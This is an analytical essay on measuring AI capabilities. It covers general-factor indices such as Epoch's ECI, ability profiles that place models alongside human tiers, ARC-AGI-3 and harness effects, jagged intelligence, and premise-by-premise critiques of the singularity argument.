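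ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. For a model with an ECI of 150, the exponent for ARC-AGI is −0.21 × (150 − 145.4), or about −0.97, so the expected score is 1/(1 + e^−0.97), or 72%. The same calculation gives 59% for WeirdML. A model with an ECI of 140 should get about 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML.

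Suppose a model scores 72% on ARC-AGI but only 39% on WeirdML. The ARC-AGI score alone would give it an ECI of 150, and the WeirdML score alone would give it 140. A simple least-squares fit to both scores gives about 148. This is closer to 150 because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope, so the error on ARC-AGI grows quickly as the estimate moves away from 150. But 148 fits neither score well, since a model with that ECI should get about 63% on ARC-AGI and 55% on WeirdML. With dozens of benchmarks, such errors partly cancel out, and the index comes closer to measuring what the benchmarks have in common.

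The formula would produce a number for each model even if the benchmarks were unrelated, so the existence of the index is no evidence that AI has a single underlying ability. The evidence is in how well the formula fits the scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for 81% of the variance on average, and for those with more than 25, 71%. Ho and colleagues write that one number can't fully describe what a model can do, and that they wanted to see how far the simplest method would go.

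By Epoch AI's figures, the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a period in which many individual benchmarks became too easy to be useful. It is harder to say whether equal steps on this scale are equal gains in ability, or where to place people on it. Epoch AI also acknowledges in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is very good in its own field.

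Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI now calculates separate versions of the index for software and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the advantage in software has lasted through most generations of Claude. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since it was one point or less for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

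### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor has already passed its peak. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For 19 of them, he had results on five well-known benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance in these results. He then dropped the science benchmark, which increased the number of models he could include to 22, and divided them by release date.

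| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that until early 2024 all the labs improved their models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data, so the models' abilities all rose together. After that, some labs trained models to reason at length before answering, while others specialised in code or tool use.

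The last figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models, which Krakauer says are too few to test. Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to see how large a first component chance alone would produce. With the seven models of the third period, the component exceeded 64% about one time in twenty. Chance produces larger components when there are fewer models, so four models could easily reach 64% without a general factor.

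Krakauer has better evidence from all five benchmarks, on which the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. He rules out the general improvement of models over time as the cause because models from the same period came out within months of one another. But the second period lasted about a year and the third only about half as long, so models in the second had more time to improve together. Benchmarks also stop separating models once most models score above 90%, and the remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers the correlations. Zhu found a share of 79% with newer models and mostly harder benchmarks, which doesn't look like a collapse.

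Krakauer also subtracted the general component from the five benchmark scores. Seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were now negative, which he takes as a sign that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic. The component is almost a plain average of the five scores, and if you subtract the average of five numbers from each of them, the remainders must add up to zero, so some have to fall when others rise. If the five remainders vary equally, their average correlation is exactly −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The correlations that stayed positive are more interesting because they suggest two smaller groups of abilities under the general one: competition mathematics with science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

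### Age, size and training for the test

Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size, vocabulary and arithmetic skill all correlate, because all three rise with age. The abilities of AI models could likewise correlate because they all rise with release date. METR's time-horizon results, for instance, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models released so far apart in the same order.

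Researchers can allow for this by subtracting from each score what the release date alone would predict. When Krakauer did so, the first component on his five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%, and every correlation stayed positive. In Zhu's study, the general factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no fall at all. The general factor remained by far the largest in both studies. The correction may go too far, because later models really are more capable. If a single deep ability had risen steadily over time, subtracting the trend would also remove much of that ability's effect on the scores.

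Model size also accounts for part of the correlation between tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) compared open models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he adjusted for the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in such studies is partly a stand-in for size. His preferred statistical model, which includes size and rescales the scores, finds two factors with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, instead of one with 72%. Rescaling the scores without including size produced almost the same split, so the number of large factors can depend on the choice of scale.

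Allowing for size can do more than weaken a correlation. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined a competition mathematics benchmark, MATH, and a reasoning benchmark, MuSR. Across 4,576 models the two correlated at about +0.50. Within a selected group of 188 models they correlated at −0.64, so the models that did better at one tended to do worse at the other. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to size, since large models beat small ones on both. It has a consequence for any attempt to rank the 188 models. When two benchmarks correlate at ρ, no weighted sum of them can correlate with both at more than

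$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

and for ρ = −0.64 that is 0.42. Any single score for those models would be a poor guide to at least one of the two abilities.

Other causes are harder to correct for. Nearly all language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so scores on two benchmarks may rise together because the same documents help with both. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on open leaderboards are modified copies of a few base models, which makes 4,000 of them much less informative than 4,000 unrelated people taking an IQ test. Labs also know the benchmarks in advance. A lab with enough money can target all of them, and its model will then lead on all of them even if the abilities are unrelated. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, target benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do.

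### One deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could have produced the scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do a bit of everything, so developers work on all the abilities, and the scores still rise together.

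The early history of language models supports the deep reading. Developers trained them only to predict the next word of fairly unsorted web text, and the models began to beat specialised programs at one language task after another. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) offers a hypothesis to explain this, that the shared training goal outweighs everything developers add later. The hypothesis fits the view that prediction is the common core of intelligence.

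AlphaGo is evidence on the other side, since it was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Claudiness also counts a little towards the contingent reading, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and on agents that operate computers, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training environments for particular industries, which they would hardly need if one ability were enough. Even that isn't decisive, since developers might be buying specialised practice because it also helps with other tasks.

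The evidence lies between these two worlds. Models from different labs have different strengths, and Hardy and colleagues found that gains from scale on one benchmark can go with losses on another, which would not happen if developers could only raise one ability. But language models have also picked up many skills that nobody trained them for, so not every ability takes separate work. Thomson's model, which Epoch AI doesn't discuss, describes a middle case in which tasks share some elements. Keeping track of a long set of instructions, for example, helps with legal work, programming and board games. A developer who improves it raises scores on every benchmark that uses it and leaves the others unchanged.

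In the deep world, machines should get better at the tasks they are still bad at without anyone working on those tasks. In the contingent world, Epoch AI expects capabilities to keep improving quite generally, but only while developers have the investment to pay for each improvement.

### A test that would separate the readings

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark for an unusual ability that no developer has trained for, and checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. A strong correlation would favour the deep reading, because no developer would have targeted that ability. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which makes the available sample look more contingent than it should.

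One candidate comes from Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), who adapted three tests that psychologists use to examine people in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. In one of them, the model has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening a box it has already found empty. Results on the three tests correlated positively with those on standard benchmarks, although the tests also measured something that the benchmarks missed. This mildly supports the deep reading, but the study covered only ten models, and the performance of some varied greatly from run to run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced another candidate in July, a complex board game that tests whether models learn from experience. Models struggled with it, but low scores alone don't favour either reading. The relevant evidence would be whether models with a higher ECI do better, and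 that can't be learned from a benchmark that nearly every model fails.

An experiment would be more convincing than any correlation between finished models. A lab could train a copy of a model on a single kind of task, then test both the original and the copy on tasks with no obvious connection to that training. If the deep reading is right, the copy should improve on all the tasks. If the contingent reading is right, it should improve only at what it practised. If Thomson's is right, it should improve on other tasks in proportion to the elements they share with the practised one. Differences in age, size or earlier training data could not explain the result, because the two models would have these in common. The lab would have to repeat the experiment with many kinds of training, since the answer may well depend on the kind. Learning to predict all sorts of text plausibly builds many abilities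 at once, while practice at one company's accounting software may build only one.

Even a clear result would apply only to differences between AI models. An ability affects the correlations only if test-takers differ in it. If every model were equally bad at something any child can do, the correlations would not show it. A general factor could account for nearly all the variation in the models' scores while they all shared a weakness that only a comparison with people would reveal.

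## What ability profiles show about humans and machines

To find a weakness that every AI model shares, researchers need human scores on the same tests. For its four-axis index of August 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected published human results on roughly 40 benchmarks. It sorted them into nine tiers, from average people and skilled generalists up to experts, top performers and committees of experts, with two tiers for high-school students. In its calculation, the lab treated each tier as another test-taker alongside the models. Each model and tier received an ability profile, a set of separate scores that are not combined into a total.

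### Why one axis failed

The Epoch Capabilities Index rates capability with a single number, and under its formula whoever has the higher number should score higher on every benchmark. This is often roughly true among models. But most people get nearly all of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI right and score near chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many models do the reverse. Whichever of the two the formula ranks higher, its prediction will be wrong on one of these benchmarks. For its own single-scale version, the lab left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which are the ones that fit a single scale worst.

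The four-axis version gives each test-taker i four abilities, θ, and gives each benchmark b four weights, λ, none of them negative. In outline, the expected score is

$$\text{score}(i,b) = g_b + (1-g_b)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\lambda_{b1}\theta_{i1}+\lambda_{b2}\theta_{i2}+\lambda_{b3}\theta_{i3}+\lambda_{b4}\theta_{i4}-d_b)}}$$

where $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $g_b$ is the score from pure guessing, 0.25 on a test with four options.

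Suppose only two of the abilities matter, puzzles and science. A person has an ability of 2 in puzzles and 0 in science, and a model has 0 in puzzles and 2 in science. On a puzzle benchmark that weights puzzle ability at 1.5 and science ability at 0.1, with a difficulty of 1 and no guessing, the person scores 88% and the model 31%. On a four-option science test with the weights swapped, the person scores 48% and the model 91%. Giving the person and the model one overall ability score each could not produce both results.

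Within a benchmark, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark needs all its abilities at once, so that the weakest one limits performance, but the computation did not converge.

### Where models stood in August 2026

The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it and on almost nothing else.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people | Forecast |
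|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, all visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, WMDP, FrontierMath | Above every human tier | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
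| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but on old data | None |

Models have a large lead over humans in science. On WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, the best model scored 81% in chemistry, while people with PhDs in the field scored 43%. Every model since 2023 has scored above the human tiers on the science axis, which is suspicious because nobody thinks a 2023 chatbot was a better chemist than a committee of chemists. As the researchers say, the tests mostly reward breadth of recall.

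The human lead on the fourth axis means even less. Nobody had run the axis's most typical benchmarks on any model newer than mid-2024, and models from that time already scored around 90% on most of them.

The researchers made the forecasts by extending the recent trend in the record score on each axis in a straight line. The 95% ranges are several years wider than the dates in the table suggest, but in the main set of results they all end by 2035.

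### How much rests on assumptions

Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contained a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. With so many blanks, repeated runs of the computation found two different sets of axes, so the researchers added two assumptions. The first was that a new release in a model family tends to improve on the last, though strong enough evidence in the data could override this. The second, which was fixed regardless of the data, was that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and committees at least as good as their members. Repeated runs did not settle on one set of axes in either of the two versions with fewer assumptions, or in a version with three axes.

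The second assumption is dominance, the rule that experts can't do worse than science graduates. It matters most for the puzzles. The table has puzzle scores for average people, panels of average people and science graduates, but none for experts on the three benchmarks that define fluid intelligence. The experts' lead over the models there comes largely from this rule. The rule may well be true, but it is odd to forecast the month in which machines will overtake experts without any expert scores.

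Some of the available human scores are based on very few people. The VPCT figure comes from three volunteers. On the hardest level of a competition mathematics benchmark, the skilled generalist is one computer science PhD student who "does not especially like mathematics", and the expert is a student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed people differently from the other six. In those four runs, the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence but about to pass every human tier on agentic work. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well.

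The evidence for more than one axis is much stronger than the evidence for where people fall on any of them. The researchers hid scores from the computation and checked how well each version predicted them. The version with four axes did better than the version with one by about 1,000 points on a logarithmic scale, with an uncertainty of about 33. The assumptions themselves added only about 107 points.

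That result is consistent with the strong general factor among AI models, because a weakness common to all of them would not affect that factor. Language models can have one to three underlying capabilities and still have jagged abilities, provided that the first claim is about how models differ from one another and the second is about how they differ from us. The ADeLe Team, a group of evaluation researchers, calls it inconsistent to believe both.

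### Measuring what each task demands

The four axes come from patterns in the scores, so new models or benchmarks can change them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the tasks instead. Its method, ADeLe, rates the demands of each question on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, five cover kinds of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes.

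Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks by how much each demands of different abilities. For example, in a story psychologists use, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, and Anne moves it while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look might rate a 4 for modelling other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with those that five people had agreed on.

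The scale for length accounts for the way longer questions can make a test look harder than it is. If a model gets simple sums right 95% of the time, it will pass a question that requires ten correct sums only about 60% of the time, even though the question needs no more mathematical ability than a single sum.

To find a model's ability on one scale, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, then find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. It got 62% of the relevant questions right, but that percentage depends on the mix of questions. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would push it below 40%, while the ability would stay at 4.3. The ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

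A profile can then predict success on a new question. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to make such predictions from the ratings. When a model gets one question right and another wrong, the program gives the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for a prediction based only on the model's average score. The figure falls to 81% for types of task that the program has not seen, and to 75% for benchmarks that it has not seen.

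That is useful evidence that profiles measure something real, but their predictions get less accurate as the questions get less familiar, and unfamiliar questions are the ones people most want predictions for.

Among the 15 models in the study, one model often scores higher than another on some abilities and lower on others. Larger models know more, while models trained to reason step by step are better at logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, at social reasoning, though only about 300 questions tested that. The strongest of the 15 was OpenAI's o1, which is now very old. The study profiled only machines, and putting people on the same scales would need something like the plan of Romero and colleagues to anchor each level to the share of the world's population that would succeed at it.

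ADeLe also gives a reason to distrust the names of benchmarks, and of axes labeled with those names. A Chinese civil service exam that researchers use to test logical reasoning turned out to require several other abilities, so a low score could reflect a weakness in any of them.

### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". Its test covers ten abilities, each counting for a tenth of the total score. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of studies of how people's test scores correlate.

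| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

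The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could keep what it had learned. One test is to ask the system how a user's draft novel ended, a day after it read the draft. Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers work around this by letting models read enormous amounts of text at once, so a model can reread a whole body of code instead of remembering it. They call this a "capability contortion" and expect it to fail for work that requires days or weeks of accumulated experience.

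*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists settled the structure of the fixed list before anyone tested an AI system on it, so a developer can't drop the abilities on which its model does badly. But the weights are as open to dispute as any others. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage would still score nine points towards general intelligence.

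*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) stresses that the total is an unweighted arithmetic mean of the ten scores, and other ways of combining them give very different results. If memory storage counted for half of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest, GPT-5 would get about 32%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, would give it zero. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the total could mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile.

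Psychologists identified human abilities by studying how people differ, so a list of those abilities is unlikely to include anything that everyone does equally well, and it can't include anything that nobody can do. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues also left out the six physical or sensory areas of a standard list, which covers abilities like touch, smell and movement. They wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs. Someone who thinks, as Klainerman does, that human thought depends on having a body will not accept that mind and body can be separated so neatly.

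Some items may also mean little for machines, and Zhou and colleagues give working memory and processing speed as examples. Leaving both out would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 62.5%, so the overall result doesn't depend on them. But the zero for memory storage is important for users to know about, and a list designed only around what machines do might well have omitted it.

The most serious limitation is that the definition can show whether a machine has caught up with an educated adult, but not how far ahead it has gone. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, on tests that run from arithmetic to calculus, and a system that proves famous conjectures would also get ten out of ten. In August 2026, GPT-5's score was still the newest on the website of Hendrycks and colleagues.

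### New puzzles, and what counts as the model

People had kept their clearest lead on the puzzles, for which there are now newer results. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its 135 handmade games come with no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is. According to R&D World, every leading model scored below 1% at launch, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

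People could solve every game, but not everyone who tried succeeded. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one game in which six of ten people finished all seven levels and one finished none. In another, only two of twelve people finished the game.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described how models were failing that May. Some detected what a control did but couldn't turn this into a general rule. Some mistook the game for another one from their training. Others finished a level without learning how the game worked, so finishing it didn't help them on the next.

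On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with OpenAI's. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model selects, while OpenAI's also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. With OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

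Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is partly fair, since 37 points depended on the harness, the software surrounding the model. But the lower score isn't obviously the true one. A person who forgot all their reasoning after every move, and had only their notes, would do worse too. The two scores suggest that an ability profile describes a model together with its harness, and that some of what looks like weak reasoning is weak memory.

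Soon afterwards, machines solved most of the older puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the competition's winning entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. In ARC Prize's own tests, the average person scored 60%, and panels of people solved nearly every puzzle. Competitors built the entries for this contest, so the results show that a machine can solve the puzzles, but not that a general-purpose model can do so routinely.

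Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the ten-ability definition, found Astra impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that the key question was how robust its new skill would be, and he expected it to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

### Jagged intelligence

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, is also concerned with robustness. In her June 2026 Yale Review essay, *Jagged Intelligence*, she argues that in people one skill often predicts similar skills, while AI systems can excel at one problem and fail at another that looks much the same to us. This claim is stronger than saying that models are good at science and bad at puzzles, because it includes unevenness within science or within arithmetic, which a profile with four or ten axes would not show.

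Mitchell's best example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Someone who assumes every number in a problem is relevant might subtract the five and answer 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on these problems than on the originals.

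That finding was good evidence about the models of 2025 and earlier. It is weak evidence about those of late 2026, because the failures people cite in this debate have often been short-lived. For example, one model failed to write exactly 269 words when asked, and another soon succeeded. The experiment is easy to repeat on current models, and the size of the drop would be informative. A correct answer to the kiwi problem alone would not be, because the problem has been in print long enough to be in the training data.

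Two of Mitchell's wider claims are easier to check. She writes that AI systems struggle with tasks that differ enough from their training data, and quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The best result on ARC-AGI-3, which was designed to test this, rose from 0.5% to at least 62.7% in six months. She also warns that high scores may come from memorising the answers. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training ended and much worse on later ones, but memorisation can't explain a proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before.

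### Mathematics and everything else

By December 2026 there were many such proofs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis that djbinder published on LessWrong that month, ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so machines were not just good at finding counterexamples.

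AI's strength within mathematics therefore looks fairly broad. Whether that makes it better at mathematics depends on what mathematics is for. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that AI can now solve major problems, but they described solving them as a stand-in for the real aim of understanding.

Outside mathematics, the results are much more mixed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Percentages on different tests have no common unit, so these scores don't show that the model is brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at office work. A person might get 30% on AutomationBench or 95%. FrontierMath does have a rough human figure. In a contest with internet access and a limit of four and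 a half hours, teams of about 40 strong mathematics students and experts together solved 35% of a set of its problems.

Success rates within one job avoid some of this difficulty. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives such rates for OpenAI's own research. In October, the company's agents finished an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Both are everyday work for OpenAI's engineers, and someone who could do the first would not usually fail at the second three times out of four. This is the kind of unevenness Mitchell describes, in current systems doing real work. OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to give the agents, so the rates also reflect what they thought worth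 trying.

Models also differ in how they respond to questions they can't answer. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue in *Machine Psychometrics* that a profile should cover such tendencies as well as abilities, since one model may be more accurate than another but worse at judging its own reliability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026), 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (both from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

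Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, the first answers about 24 of the remaining 40 wrongly and declines to answer the other 16. At a rate of 4%, the second answers only one or two wrongly. Their knowledge scores are the same, but a doctor could rely on the second model and would have to check every answer from the first. One leading model has almost stopped guessing, so the high rates of the others look like a result of how developers train them rather than a permanent feature of machine intelligence.

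Physical control is a newer addition to the profile. Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models operate a simulated humanoid robot in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. That is remarkable for a system trained mainly on text and images, but people control their own bodies far more reliably.

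### Which gaps are closing

Most gaps that researchers have measured more than once are closing, and some have closed very fast. In August, the clearest finding of the four-axis index was that humans led on abstract puzzles. By December, a purpose-built system had beaten the average person on ARC-AGI-2, and a general model with the right harness had nearly completed ARC-AGI-3.

The gaps between people and models also change, partly because researchers look for new ones. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that people could solve but models, when tested, could not. As long as anyone can still build such a test, people are ahead at something. But because researchers search for these gaps, finding one doesn't show how much of human ability models still lack. The time models take to catch up is more informative, and for ARC-AGI-3 it was about six months.

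The ability to retain what is learned is the strongest candidate for a lasting gap between humans and machines. GPT-5's total score was more than twice GPT-4's, but both scored zero for memory storage, so progress on other abilities did not improve this one. The Astra result shows that better software can sustain a model's reasoning through a single game, but not that the model would learn from that game and play the next one better, as a person would. If models gain this kind of memory, other gaps could shrink too, because an engineer who fails at a task today can usually do it after a few weeks in the job.

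## What the singularity argument assumes

A lasting gap in memory, or in any other ability, matters to the singularity argument only if it stops machines from designing better machines. A machine that can do this may start a series in which each machine designs a better one, whereas composing better music than any person does nothing to improve the next machine. Versions of the argument differ in their other assumptions, and some depend on a measure of intelligence much more than others.

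### Good's argument in numbered premises

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) restates Good's argument in three premises. In these premises, "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as the average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
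2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise holds only if there are no obstacles, such as a war, a shortage of money or a decision not to build the machines.

The premises and the reasoning behind them make four claims, which need different things from a scale.

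| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Machines will match the average person, then pass the best one | An order that includes people and machines |
| A better designer can design a better machine | An order on one ability, machine design |
| The gains don't shrink too fast from one generation to the next | Ratios, or at least meaningful intervals |
| Enough gains add up to superintelligence | Meaningful intervals, because the definition compares distances |

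The first claim is less important than it looks. A machine with very uneven abilities may have no definite rank above or below the average person, but Chalmers points out that the series needn't start at the human level. It could start with a system far below people overall, as long as that system could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one.

For the argument to work, whoever builds the first such machine must also use a method that people can improve. Chalmers notes that biological reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but putting more effort into it doesn't produce exceptionally intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer has the same drawback, since a more faithful copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning is more promising because researchers can usually improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

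The argument depends mostly on the third claim, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the series. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level, however long the series continues. Every machine is more intelligent than its predecessor in both cases, so ranking the machines isn't enough to distinguish an intelligence explosion from growth that levels off.

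Chalmers also wrote that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a rise from 100 to 10,000 becomes a rise from 2 to 4, so a hundredfold gain looks like a doubling. He therefore allowed only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence. This restriction is weak because people's intuitions about the distances between a mouse, a chimp and Einstein differ widely.

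### An explosion without a measure of intelligence

Chalmers's better answer to people who doubt that intelligence is one thing is a second version of his argument, which replaces intelligence with two specific capacities. G is a capacity that helps to create more of itself, such as programming ability. H is a capacity people care about, such as the ability to do science.

Write G(a) for how much of the capacity system a has, and G′(a) for the highest G that it could build into another system. G amplifies itself if people can build a system with more G than they have, and if the following holds for all the systems that descend from that one:

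$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)} \quad \text{whenever } G(a) > G(b)$$

Suppose human programmers have a G of 100 and can build a machine with 110. The machine has 1.1 times their ability, so it can build one with at least 121, which can build one with at least 133.

H only has to follow G loosely. For any level of H, however high, there must be some level of G that guarantees it. If a hundredfold increase in scientific ability required a thousandfold increase in programming ability, the explosion in scientific ability would still come, but later.

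The loose link between G and H requires only that systems can be ranked on each. But the condition on G divides one system's score by another's, so it requires a ratio scale. Chalmers has therefore replaced a measure of general intelligence with a measure of one ability. This is still an improvement, because people can test a machine's ability to design machines by examining what it produces.

Chalmers considers it an open question whether H follows G. The answer depends on whether abilities rise together. If a single underlying ability accounts for most of what AI models do, models that get better at programming will also get better at science and diplomacy. If the abilities are separate, programming could improve explosively while diplomacy didn't improve at all. Chalmers suggests that machines that were very good at design could then build others that were good at diplomacy. That seems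 plausible where designers can tell whether they have succeeded, but success is much harder to judge for a peace treaty than for a computer program.

Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle to a singularity. People might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might see no advantage in creating successors.

### Harder problems and bottlenecks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts that machine intelligence can grow fast enough for long enough to produce an explosion. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to rise a thousandfold, and most accounts of an explosion require faster growth.

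Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the first fish are easy to catch and the rest are deeper and warier. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip by spending enormously more on it. Thorstad adds that machines doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

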